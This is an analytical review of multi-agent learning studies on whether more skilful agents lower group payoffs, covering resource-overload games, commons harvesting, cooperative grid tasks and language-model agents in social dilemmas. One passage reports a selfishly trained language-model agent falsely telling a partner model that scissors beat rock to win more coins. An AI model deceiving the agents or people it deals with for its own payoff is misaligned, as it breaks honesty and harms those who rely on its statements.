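*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, by the physicist Neil Johnson, puts small language models into a game of this kind. In each round, seven agents decide whether to request a shared resource, such as a charging slot, or to hold back. The resource can serve $C$ agents and overloads if more than $C$ request it. Johnson tried every value of $C$ from 1 to 6. The collective outcome is the share of rounds with an overload, so a lower share is better.

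An agent that requests the resource scores +1 if there is no overload and −1 if there is. An agent that holds back scores +1 in an overload and −1 otherwise.

Each agent contains a language model with between 124 million and 410 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, but *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) also found frequent overloads with large commercial models. Each agent's model receives the number of requests in each recent round as a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next digit. A separate program adds up the probabilities that the model gives to the digits from 0 to $C$. The sum, $f$, is the forecast probability that the next round will not overload.

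The agent then requests the resource with probability

$$q_i = p_i f + (1 - p_i)(1 - f)$$

where $p_i$, its disposition, is a number between 0 and 1. An agent with $p_i = 1$ follows the forecast, one with $p_i = 0$ does the opposite, and one with $p_i = 0.5$ tosses a fair coin whatever the forecast. Training leaves the language models unchanged. It adjusts only $p_i$.

The study compares five levels of sophistication:

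| Level | Language models | Dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | Fixed |
| 2 | Identical | Learned |
| 3 | Different | Fixed at 1 |
| 4 | Different | Learned |
| 5 | Different | Learned, and agents form groups with similar ones |

Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 and simulated the other three, using 20 random seeds with 500 rounds each. When capacity was scarce, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 had the most. Levels 4 and 5 also overloaded often, with level 5 doing so in 91.5% of rounds at capacity 1. When capacity was plentiful, the order reversed and levels 4 and 5 almost never overloaded. The curves crossed where capacity was about half the number of agents, and the same happened with 11 and 15 agents.

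Johnson concludes that sophistication hurts when $C/N$ is below about 0.5 and helps when it is above.

### The same curves from fair coins

Agents at the lowest level have an advantage that the table of levels does not show, because they request the resource with probability $C/N$, so their average demand matches the capacity exactly. The study's premise is that agents know neither the capacity nor the number of agents, but this holds only at the higher levels. Agents at those levels get some indirect information about capacity because the outside program uses $C$ to calculate $f$, but the dispositions then largely cancel it.

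To see why, take the starting dispositions at levels 4 and 5, which run in equal steps from 0 to 1 and add up to 3.5. If all seven models make the same forecast, the expected number of requests is

$$\sum_i q_i = 3.5 f + 3.5(1 - f) = 3.5$$

Average demand starts at half the group regardless of what the models predict or what the capacity is, because the forecast drops out of the calculation. The average would be the same if each of the seven agents decided by flipping a fair coin.

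Learning does not necessarily change this. At level 5, typically three agents follow the forecast, three oppose it and one is near 0.5, so average demand is again about 3.5. Johnson reports that when capacity is plentiful, average demand stays around three to four instead of rising to use it.

That makes fair coins a natural comparison, and their results are easy to calculate. The table shows how often seven agents overload the resource, and how often an average agent scores +1, if they request it with probability $C/N$ or with probability 1/2:

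| Capacity | Overloads, $C/N$ | Overloads, fair coins | Wins, $C/N$ | Wins, fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% | 23% | 45% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% | 29% | 38% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% | 33% | 34% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% | 38% | 38% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% | 43% | 45% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% | 52% | 49% |

Agents that decide by flipping a fair coin overload the resource more often than level 1 agents at capacities up to 3, and less often from capacity 4. The crossover comes when the ratio of capacity to group size is about 0.5, as it does for Johnson's sophisticated agents. It would also be close to 0.5 in groups of 11 or 15, because average demand from coin-flipping agents is always half the group. At capacity 1, they overload the resource in 93.75% of rounds, slightly more than the 91.5% for level 5 agents.

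So the main pattern in the study doesn't require intelligence or learning. Agents whose demand averages 3.5 will overload a small resource and rarely overload a large one. Johnson's robustness test doesn't rule this out either, because its random starting dispositions are drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and so also average one half.

The step from level 3 to level 4 has a similar problem. Level 3 fixes every disposition at 1, while level 4 starts them at values from 0 to 1 and lets them change. A difference between the two levels could come from the learning or from the new starting values. A plot of overloads from the first round onwards would help separate these two causes, but Johnson discards the first 50 rounds of each run as a warm-up.

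The comparison between levels 4 and 5 is much better controlled because both use the same models, starting dispositions and random seeds, and only level 5 lets agents form groups. With 15 agents, grouping lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population and raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%.

Johnson attributes the difference to the size of the groups that act together, which are similar to the crowds in the minority game. If all seven agents act together, the variance of demand is proportional to $7^2 = 49$. If they form groups of three, three and one, it is proportional to $3^2 + 3^2 + 1^2 = 19$. For seven independent agents, the sum is 7. However, the result is about how much agents act alike, and because Johnson programmed the grouping rule, it is unclear whether agents would form such groups on their own.

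### Who fails in an overload

Despite the study's title, the agents that cause the overloads hardly look intelligent when judged by their own rewards. At level 5 and capacity 1, an agent that always held back would have won about nine rounds in ten, and the followers came close, winning 84.2%. After a run of overloads, the forecast probability of a free slot is low, so followers mostly hold back and the agents that oppose the forecast mostly request.

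The overloads therefore come mainly from the agents that are worst at earning their reward. Three of them requested most of the time, and any one could usually have won by holding back, because the other two would still have overloaded the resource. The successful agents reduced demand. Johnson accurately describes the high individual win rates and frequent overloads as individuals profiting while the system fails, but their profit did not cause the failure.

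Greater competence would not necessarily have fixed the problem, though, because the reward conflicts with the goal. Suppose the capacity is 1 and the same two agents request the resource in every round. The resource overloads every time, so those two lose and the other five win. Neither loser can do better by switching alone, because if one held back, the resource would not overload and holding back would score −1. This is a Nash equilibrium with an overload rate of 100%.

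In another equilibrium, one agent always requests the resource and the other six hold back. The resource never overloads, but only one agent wins. The rewards sum to 3 in the first equilibrium and −5 in the second. The table shows the same conflict. Agents that request with probability $C/N$ have by far the fewest overloads at capacity 1 but win only half as often as coin-tossers.

Skilful agents could thus overload the resource permanently and be well rewarded for it, which would be a real case of competent agents producing a bad collective outcome. The study does not show that its agents reached such a state. Evidence for it would be a win rate for the whole group that rises over a run while overloads become more frequent, but the main paper reports averages for followers and their opposites separately. Its list of supplementary material includes exact calculations for the first two levels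 and tests with random dispositions, but no test that gives every level the same information about capacity.

That missing test matters for the study's practical advice. Johnson recommends that a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging stations run identical, cheap software in every vehicle. This works if the software requests a slot with probability 2/7, which overloads the stations in 32% of rounds. Equally cheap software that requested a slot with probability 1/2 would overload them in 77% of rounds.

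## Tasks that unfold over many steps

In the games so far, each round starts afresh, so a charging station that overloads today works again tomorrow. In many tasks, though, an action also changes what will be available later. A fishing crew that catches too much gets its reward now but leaves fewer fish to breed, so all the crews have fewer fish to catch later. Agents in such tasks have to learn whole sequences of actions, which gives them more ways to do badly, only some of which are explained by selfish rewards.

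### Harvesting a stock that grows back

A simple model of a renewable stock is logistic growth, in which the stock grows fastest at half its maximum size and stops growing at the maximum. Let $S_t$ be the stock in period $t$ and $h$ the fraction that the agents harvest in each period. With a growth rate of 0.5 and a ceiling of 100,

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + 0.5\,S_t\left(1 - \frac{S_t}{100}\right) - h\,S_t$$

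If $h$ stays the same, the stock settles where growth equals harvest, at $S = 100(1 - 2h)$. The harvest per period is then $100\,h(1-2h)$:

| Fraction harvested | Stock | Harvest per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the agents always catch as much as they can, and catch a larger fraction of the stock as they become more skilful, G rises from 8 to 12.5, then falls back to 8, and eventually the agents destroy the stock. With 21 agents at the bar, G also rose and fell as the crowd on one night grew, whereas here only the agents' skill changes.

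A skilful agent doesn't have to catch everything it can. A lone agent that wants the largest long-run harvest stops at 0.25. Now suppose $n$ agents each choose their own fraction $h_i$, and $h$ is the total. Agent $i$ receives $100\,h_i(1-2h)$ per period in the long run, which is highest when $h_i = 0.5 - h$, taking the others' fractions as fixed. When all the agents do this, $h = \frac{n}{2(n+1)}$ and

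$$G = \frac{50\,n}{(n+1)^2}$$

That is 12.5 for one agent, 11.1 for two, 8 for four and 3.6 for twelve. These agents plan perfectly for the long run, but they still overharvest because each bears only part of the loss from a smaller stock. As $n$ grows, G approaches zero. The economist H. Scott Gordon reached a similar conclusion about fisheries in 1954. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) recounts how he showed that competition for a resource open to everyone eliminates the surplus that coordinated users could have kept.

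Real learners may not look so far ahead, and overharvesting increases their harvest at first. If agents switch from taking 25% of the stock to taking 40%, their next harvest rises from 12.5 to 20. Their harvest stays above 12.5 for five periods, then drops below that. Their total harvest since the switch doesn't fall behind what they would have had without it until the fourteenth period. An agent that gives little weight to later rewards would count the switch as an improvement. The same review cites a result that users deplete a stock if they are impatient enough.

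### From plenty to depletion and back

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, tested learning agents on a resource of this kind. The agents move around a grid and earn rewards by collecting apples. An empty spot can grow a new apple, with a chance that depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of a new apple at each step |
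|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a patch that loses its last apple stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can also fire a beam that takes another agent out of the game for 25 steps. Neither firing nor being hit changes an agent's reward directly. Each agent learns independently, using its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring.

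The total harvest went through three phases, which the researchers call naivety, tragedy and maturity. Apples remained plentiful for about the first 900 episodes. At first the agents moved at random and picked up whatever apples they came across, which already gave a total close to the highest they would ever reach. They then learned to head for denser patches and to stop firing the beam, since firing it brought them no benefit at that stage.

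The harvest collapsed from about episode 900. The agents now collected apples so quickly that, at the worst point, no apples were left about halfway through each episode. Their harvest was less than half what it had been when they moved at random.

From about episode 1,500, the agents learned to fire the beam at rivals when apples were scarce, and later also when they were more plentiful. Each hit removed a harvester from the game for a while, which gave the apples time to grow back. The total harvest recovered and ended slightly above its starting level.

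The harvesting model predicts the collapse as agents become better at catching, and it also fits the recovery. If a group would catch 0.4 of the stock with everyone playing, but three-eighths of its members are out of the game at any moment, the fraction caught drops to 0.25 and the harvest returns to its maximum.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, an agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, and its reward rose steadily, so the learning algorithm could find a policy of restraint. The same test would have been uninformative on the larger map, which the researchers had designed so that one agent could not strip it. In the second experiment, they disabled the beam on the larger map, and the agents still often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, even late in training.

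Even after the recovery, the agents fell short of the best possible outcome. In a run where only one of twelve agents could fire, that agent took over a small territory, kept the apples there growing and collected more than any other agent. The others mostly stripped the rest of the map. The researchers then estimated how rewards would change with the number of agents using the firing policy. Late in training, an agent did better by firing however many others fired, so everyone fires at equilibrium. But the average reward was highest when seven agents did not fire.

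Perolat and colleagues conclude that learning agents may continually improve in "competence" while their rewards stay flat or fall. They infer this improvement from behaviour, such as faster harvesting, and don't check whether each agent's policy was a good response to the others' policies. The inference is reasonable because harvesting faster takes skill, but it doesn't show how close the agents were to an equilibrium when their rewards were lowest.

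### Later harvesting experiments

Researchers have since turned the apple game into a standard benchmark called Commons Harvest, and recent studies have varied the conditions that the 2017 paper kept fixed.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) varies the number of agents. A single agent did best. Groups of two to four maintained a good harvest in all five training runs, but the harvest collapsed in groups of five to seven. The paper's explanation is that each agent in a larger group bears a smaller share of the harm from overharvesting. An agent that takes too much earns more at first, but then the others learn to do the same and all end up worse off.

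The formula for $n$ agents predicts a gradual decline instead of a threshold, with G falling from 8 for four agents to 6.9 for five. The difference probably comes from how the apples grow. A logistic stock recovers from any level above zero, but apples never regrow in a bare patch, so a small increase in harvesting can destroy the patch for the rest of the episode.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that, in a similar game, the collective reward under two baseline methods climbed quickly to a peak, then dropped and settled well below it. Agents whose rewards also included altruism and fairness learned more slowly but kept improving, and ended at about the level where the baseline agents had peaked. Stopping the baseline training early would therefore have produced a similar harvest. These results confirm that G can fall during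 training, but not that it can fall below random play, because the paper's description of the curves compares the final level with the peak and not with untrained behaviour.

The best evidence on the size of the loss comes from Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a set of nine tasks with the same learning algorithm (PPO) under different rewards. These are five of the group's final scores:

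| Task | Individual reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 420 |
| Harvest, two closed rooms | 71 | 338 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 505 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 726 |

In Clean Up, apples grow only while some agents clean a polluted river, and agents get no direct reward for cleaning. In Gift Refinement, a token becomes more valuable when an agent gives it away. In Coop Mining, agents can dig iron alone or work together to dig gold, which is worth more.

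Agents with individual rewards left fewer than two apples on the map on average in each version of Harvest, compared with about 18 to 24 for agents with a team reward. The scores show how much worse agents did with selfish rewards by the end of training, but not whether those agents had become worse or had never improved.

Guo and colleagues also put agents trained on the two kinds of reward into the same game. On the open Harvest map, a single selfish agent badly harmed the others by taking the last apple from patch after patch. But an agent collected more by being selfish only when some of the others were already selfish. If all the others showed restraint, it collected more by showing restraint too.

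This differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is better whatever the other agent does. In Harvest, a group that had learned restraint might keep it even under selfish rewards, so the collapse may depend on where learning starts. However, the comparison involves only two trained policies, and an agent that took slightly more than its share without emptying any patch might still gain.

### Larger networks with opposite effects

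Giving agents more capacity to learn does not always make them more selfish. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) compared smaller and larger neural networks in two games, each with two learning agents.

In Gathering, an agent earns 1 for each apple it collects, and each apple returns after a fixed delay, however many others have been picked. An agent can remove a rival for a while by hitting it twice with a beam. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. If both are nearby when one touches it, both receive a reward, which is larger than the reward for a catch made alone.

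Agents with larger networks fired more often in Gathering but hunted together more often in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute both results to larger networks making the harder behaviour in each game easier to learn. In Gathering, the harder behaviour is firing, which is harmful. Hitting a moving rival takes coordination, while an agent can collect apples in peace almost independently of the other agent. In Wolfpack, the harder behaviour is hunting together, which is helpful.

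The researchers also changed how much weight agents gave to future rewards and how much past experience they stored for training:

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More firing | More joint hunting |
| More weight on future rewards | More firing | Less joint hunting |
| More stored experience | Less firing | More joint hunting |

Patience encourages restraint when a resource needs time to recover, but in Gathering it encourages attacks. Apples in Gathering return on schedule whatever the agents do, so leaving them unpicked has no future benefit. Removing a rival with the beam lets the attacker collect apples undisturbed afterward, and a patient agent gives that future benefit more weight. More experience, by contrast, mainly helped agents dodge the beam.

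These comparisons measure behaviour, not G. The researchers separately found that in many versions of Gathering, two aggressive agents earned less than two peaceful ones, so more firing probably lowered the total there. The same kind of beam raised the total in Perolat and colleagues' game, where the apples needed time without harvesting to grow back.

The network comparison also involves different agents, rather than the same agents before and after training. Within a training run, differences in aggression mostly appeared early and persisted. When further learning changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

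### Tokens on a grid

Selfish learners can also do badly when collected resources do not regrow. Besides their two-token example, Tumer and colleagues trained ten agents on a 10-by-10 grid of tokens worth between 0 and 1. Each episode lasts ten moves, and collected tokens do not return until the next episode. The agents observe only their own position and use Q-learning, which estimates the future reward for each move from each square.

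With selfish rewards, the total value collected dropped early in training, never recovered, and ended below what random moves would have collected. Tumer and colleagues attribute this to all the agents trying to get the most valuable tokens. The pattern was similar for 100 agents on a 32-by-32 grid with 32 moves per episode. Very small groups of selfish agents performed acceptably, but performance got worse quickly as the number of agents grew.

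Agents that received the team reward also did worse at first. Their reward was G itself, so misalignment can't explain the drop. The researchers attribute it to noise. Each agent receives the total value that all ten collect, which varies mostly because of the other nine. An agent may make a poor move just as the others find several good tokens, and then learn to repeat that move. Such coincidences average out over many episodes, and these agents did recover. With 100 agents, the noise was greater and learning took longer.

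Agents with an aligned reward also got worse early on, so the early fall is weak evidence against selfish rewards. The failure to recover with selfish rewards is better evidence, because the same algorithm recovered with the team reward and performed almost optimally with rewards that were both aligned and less noisy.

But the final result raises another question, because there is a limit on how badly skilful selfish agents can do in this game. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent would earn more by switching to the path it takes in the best joint plan. On that path, it would collect at least every token that no agent is collecting now, so its present reward must be worth at least as much as those tokens. Added up over all agents, the tokens they collect are worth at least as much as the ones they miss from the best plan. G at equilibrium is therefore at least half of the best possible total.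 (In the two-token example it was two-thirds.)

So selfish agents can do worse than random at equilibrium only if random moves collect more than half of the best total. If random moves collect less than that and the agents still do worse, at least one agent could have earned more by going after tokens that nobody was collecting. Such a mistake is quite plausible, because agents that see only their own position cannot tell that a token is gone, and the best place to look changes whenever the others learn. The experiment is good evidence that independent learners with selfish rewards can do worse than random, but weaker evidence that they did so because they had become skilful.

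### Rovers that learn fast and then stop

A reward can be free of noise and still be misaligned. In *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, Agogino and Tumer simulated ten planetary rovers that observe points of interest. A rover gets more information from a point the closer it is, and G counts only the closest rover's observation of each point. Each rover's controller comes from its own population of ten small neural networks. After every episode, the learning algorithm adds a mutated copy of one network to the population and deletes the worst.

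Under the selfish reward, a rover received credit for everything it observed, as if it were alone. These rovers improved quickly at first, faster than those trained on G. Their performance on G then levelled off without falling, while the rovers trained on G kept improving slowly and overtook them.

The selfish reward is easy to learn from because the other rovers can't affect it, but it counts the same information several times. Suppose two points are worth 10 and 6 to a rover that gets close. If each of two rovers visits a different point, their rewards add up to 16, and G is also 16. If the second rover moves to the better point, its reward rises from 6 to 10 while the first rover's stays at 10. Their rewards now add up to 20, but G drops to 10.

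In the experiment, all ten rovers started each episode from the same place, so even untrained rovers probably duplicated a lot of each other's work. That may be why selfish training did not make the total worse. In a harder test with 30 rovers and new locations for the points in every episode, the selfish reward was especially ineffective. Agogino and Tumer suggest that rovers often went to valuable points that others were already observing.

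### One key for two doors

In some tasks, agents earn more for themselves while the group's success falls, even though their rewards do not encourage selfish behaviour. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (journal version, 2026) describes a grid with two agents, two locked doors and one key. Each agent receives a small reward for opening its own door, and both also receive a larger reward if both doors are open. The first agent therefore has to drop the key after using it so that the other can pick it up.

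Once an agent has opened its door, it no longer needs the key and loses nothing by dropping it. But the agents see only the squares immediately around them, so one that finds the key cannot tell whether the other has already used it.

The researchers trained nine algorithms, each in ten runs. In every case, the agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With three of the algorithms, including independent PPO, the agents still earned more than random agents because they had learned to open their own doors. An agent that kept the key was also reducing its own expected reward, so it had failed to learn what was good for itself. On a plot, this failure can be mistaken for selfish skill harming the group.

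Most of the paper is a search for the cause. The researchers tested several possibilities:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| One agent with a key and a door | The agent could learn the task |
| An algorithm that explores more | Still below random |
| Agents know whether they hold the key and whether their door is open | Still below random |
| Agents know their own last action | One algorithm did much better than random, the others still failed |

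The successful algorithm was a plain policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely after it has led to a higher return. Its agents also had a memory and knew their last action, which let them connect dropping a key with a much later reward. Their success still varied a lot during training, but an extra term in the learning rule, designed to account for changes in the other agent's policy, made it steadier.

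These results indicate that the agents struggled to connect an action with its delayed effect, and that having a partner that was also learning made this harder. They don't fully explain why the PPO-based algorithms failed even with the extra information. The researchers suggest that PPO's limit on how much each update can change a policy may have contributed.

### Telling the causes apart

The apple, token and key experiments all produced results below random play, but for different reasons. Several checks help to identify the cause:

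| Check | Points to the selfish reward | Points to another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Train one agent alone | It learns the task | It fails, so the task or exploration is too hard |
| Give the same learners the team reward | G stays high or recovers | G stays low, perhaps because of noise |
| Stop the other agents from learning and train one | Its own reward rises and G falls | Its own reward and G both rise, so simultaneous learning was the problem |
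| Explore more or train for longer | G stays low | G recovers |
| Give agents a memory or more information | G stays low | G recovers |

The team-reward check is the most direct of these because it changes only the reward. A good result is strong evidence that the learner could handle the task and that the selfish reward was the obstacle. A bad result is harder to interpret because the team reward adds noise of its own. In Clean Up, Guo and colleagues also let agents share their rewards partially. When each agent valued another's reward half as much as its own, the group scored 1,780, compared with 970 for the full team reward and zero for individual rewards. Comparing individual rewards with only the full team reward would have greatly understated how much selfishness lowered the score.

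Longer training can also mislead. Perolat and colleagues' agents recovered after episode 1,500 because they had learned to remove one another from the game, and without the beam they continued to strip the map. If longer training had been the only check, the recovery would have suggested that the collapse was a temporary learning problem.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) applies the same check to agents with memory, whose rewards included concern for others. They harvested less than agents without memory, possibly because they needed more training. Doubling the training from 7 million to 14 million frames left most of them almost unchanged, so that explanation is unlikely. One type of learner kept improving, while another collapsed into agents fighting each other with the beam, so conflict between agents does not reliably protect the apples.

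The most direct test of whether greater competence lowers G is to stop all but one of the agents from learning. The remaining agent then learns against fixed policies, which shows whether it gains from the change that harms the group. The mixed groups that Guo and colleagues assembled come close to this test, since every policy in them is fixed. They also show that the result depends on the partners' policies. In Harvest, an agent would have reason to switch to the selfish policy if some of its partners were selfish, but not if all of them were restrained.

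## Groups of language-model agents

The learners in the harvesting and token experiments began by acting randomly. A large language model has already learned from human text, and its developer has usually trained it further to be helpful, so it may cooperate before anyone rewards it for cooperating. Training it on its own payoff might then lower the group's result. Whether more capable models do worse together without such training is a separate question.

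### Training on an agent's own payoff

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three two-player games of ten rounds each. They prompted each agent to maximise its total points, then used reinforcement learning to adjust a small set of added weights to raise those points. Both players were copies of the model in training.

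One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. In Split No-Comm, the agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls, and each agent values each kind of item at either 1 or 10 apiece. Both agents request quantities at the same time. If they ask for more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests.

Trust-and-Split uses the same rule for ten coins. Each agent holds a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents each send one message to the other before they make their requests.

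Every model learned to play greedily in every game. In Split No-Comm, the agents asked for all of everything, including items that were worth little to them. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other honestly which hand they held, and then both asked for all ten coins. The table shows the average payoff per agent and round for Qwen-2.5-7B, with the best possible payoffs calculated by hand:

| Game | Best possible | Trained on own payoff | With Advantage Alignment |
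|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1.0 | 2.96 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 83.5 | 111.4 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 29.0 | 41.3 |

Whether selfish training lowered G depended on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models started above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it, ending below the 2.25 that agents choosing at random would have averaged. In the other two games, the Llama and Gemma models started low and rose straight to the greedy payoff, so training probably helped them. The Qwen models rose above the greedy payoff for a while and then fell back.

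Rewards in Trust-and-Split have little room to fall below those of uninformed agents. Two agents that ignored their hands and asked for five coins each would average 27.5, exactly what two fully greedy agents get. In one of the paper's test runs, learning stalled close to the untrained model's behaviour, and the reward was about 27. Selfish training in this game mostly failed to keep an improvement that the agents had briefly found.

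A greedy agent gains very little in Trust-and-Split. If the agent with the losing hand asks for all ten coins instead of none, it gets five, worth 5 points to it, and its partner loses 50 points. Each agent has the losing hand half the time, so a greedy agent gains 2.5 points a round on average and its partner loses 25. This holds whether or not the partner is also greedy.

Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both payoffs. Two of these agents earned 49.9 each, so the learning algorithm could find the cooperative solution. When one of them was paired with a selfishly trained agent instead, it earned 17.5 and the selfish agent earned 50.6.

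In another test, one agent trained with a fixed partner, GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI set to low reasoning effort. The learner's payoff rose over training and its partner's fell. Sometimes the learner falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. This is good evidence that the agents had become more skilful at earning their own reward, and were not just confused by a partner that kept changing.

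Advantage Alignment, the remedy in the table's last column, changes the learning rule but keeps each agent's payoff the same. The new rule also reinforces moves that help an agent's partner if the agent's own recent moves have gone well for it, and discourages them if its recent moves have gone badly. The trained agents mostly cooperated with cooperators and retaliated against greedy partners, and a new selfish learner facing one of them learned to cooperate.

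But two of the eight full training runs still ended in greedy play. When the researchers applied the same settings to Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, all three runs broke down. The rule also requires information during training about how well each move worked out for the partner, which competing companies may not want to share.

### Users who copy what works

Selfish improvement can also happen without any change to a model's weights, if people switch to whichever assistant earns more. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to write strategies for three group games, with instructions to take either a selfish or a collective attitude, and to turn the strategies into code. Then 512 simulated users played the games through these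 programs. After each generation, each user compared payoffs with a random peer and tended to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more.

In larger groups, the population moved towards selfish instructions and low total payoffs. The public goods game suggests why. Each player keeps 1 point or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and shares them equally. In a group of four, a contributor gets back half a point of its own contribution, so keeping the point gains 0.5. In a group of 64, keeping it gains 0.97. (Many of the strategies also react to what the others did earlier, which this calculation ignores.)

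Players had more to lose in the game with a shared stock. If all players harvest with restraint, each earns 2 points a round, or 40 over the game's 20 rounds. If they all harvest intensively in the first round, each earns 4 points and the stock is permanently depleted.

The group result can therefore get worse even if no developer changes its model. The simulation does not predict how fast real users would switch, and it assumes that users see one another's payoffs but not the harm to the group.

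### Reasoning models and public goods

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics and programming. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether it also makes them cooperate less. In their public goods game, four players have 100 points each and either keep them or contribute them to a project that doubles the total and shares it equally. Contributing leaves a player 50 points worse off than keeping the points, but gives each of the other three players 50 more. The prompt explains the rules but does not give the player a goal.

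The models played this game once in each of 100 trials:

| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Trials in which the model contributed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1 | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The same model with extended thinking | 99% → 93% |

The first three rows compare separately released models, which may differ in more than their reasoning. Only the Claude row compares the same model with reasoning on and off, and its drop of six percentage points is the smallest of the four.

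The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write a set number of reasoning steps before it decided. With fifteen steps, it contributed in 33% of trials instead of 96%. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last of five was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", an aim that does not appear in the rules of the game. Part of the effect may come from the model adding a selfish goal.

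In a second experiment, groups of four played ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. These figures appear to count only what a group gained beyond what it would have had if every player had kept all their points, a gain of at most 4,000. Adding the points players could have kept brings the totals to about 7,900 and 4,700.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. The models saw the results of the previous round, and GPT-4o contributed less and less when it played with o1. In groups with two copies of each model, the contribution rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%, even though o1 had begun to contribute more.

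In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a longer game with seven copies of one model and again gave them no goal. In each of 15 rounds, each agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 before sharing them. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. A reward moved one token from giver to receiver, while a punishment cost the punisher one token and its target three.

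Reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6 tokens on average, and four conventional models between 13.7 and 18.7. The two groups' payoffs overlapped, although their average contributions did not. GPT-4o-mini, a conventional model, contributed 14.9 tokens and earned 41.4 a round, less than the reasoning model o1-preview, which contributed 9.2 and earned 43.5.

The study also ran one reasoning model, o3-mini, at three levels of effort. Without punishments, the average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 for each token contributed, which gives the third column here:

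| Reasoning effort | Contribution | Payoff without punishments | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 47.5 | 37.0 |

At higher reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more but earned less. Punishment can explain the drop in earnings, since each punishment destroys four tokens, but free-riding cannot, because contributions rose. At high effort, the agents earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. However, the high-effort result comes from a single run, and payoffs at medium effort varied widely.

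Neither study gave the models an explicit goal, so a low contribution is not clear evidence of competence. GPT-4o may have contributed because it failed to work out that keeping its points would earn it more, or because it was following a cooperative habit. Li and Shirado think that training on human feedback encourages such habits. The models' written reasons in the other study also suggest different aims. o1-mini explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, while Llama-3.3-70B wrote about maximising the project's earnings. These experiments are better evidence about which goals models adopt by default than about what happens when agents pursue the same goal more skilfully.

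### Agents with a stated goal

A prompt can be enough to make a model play selfishly. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) studied agents based on Gemini Pro that were prompted to maximise their own utility in the current round and ignore future rounds. In one game the agents bid for shares of a resource, and in another they acted as firms whose combined output lowers the price. Without any training, they converged to the Nash equilibrium, apart from small random deviations. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar risk when five service agents share one server, since requests that make sense for each agent can together exceed the server's capacity.

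To test whether more capable models make such overloads worse, Mori and co-authors put GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 into the resource game that Johnson had used for much smaller models. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* reports in one sentence that the larger models did worse, but gives no overload rates or prompts for these tests. The models also come from three companies and differ in much more than size. The comparison with coin-tossers is also relevant to these results.

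*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) compared two stated goals using the same models. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters shared a simulated economy for 30 rounds. They spent energy on every token they wrote and earned it by answering exam questions. An agent that ran out stopped until another donated some. The prompt told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. The agents remembered the last ten rounds but received no further training.

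With the selfish goal, the three smaller models earned between 1.13 and 1.42 units of energy for each unit they spent. The two larger ones earned 0.55 and 0.38 and soon ran out of energy. With the group goal, no model earned as much as it spent. The smaller agents gave the larger ones energy to restart, and the larger ones used it inefficiently.

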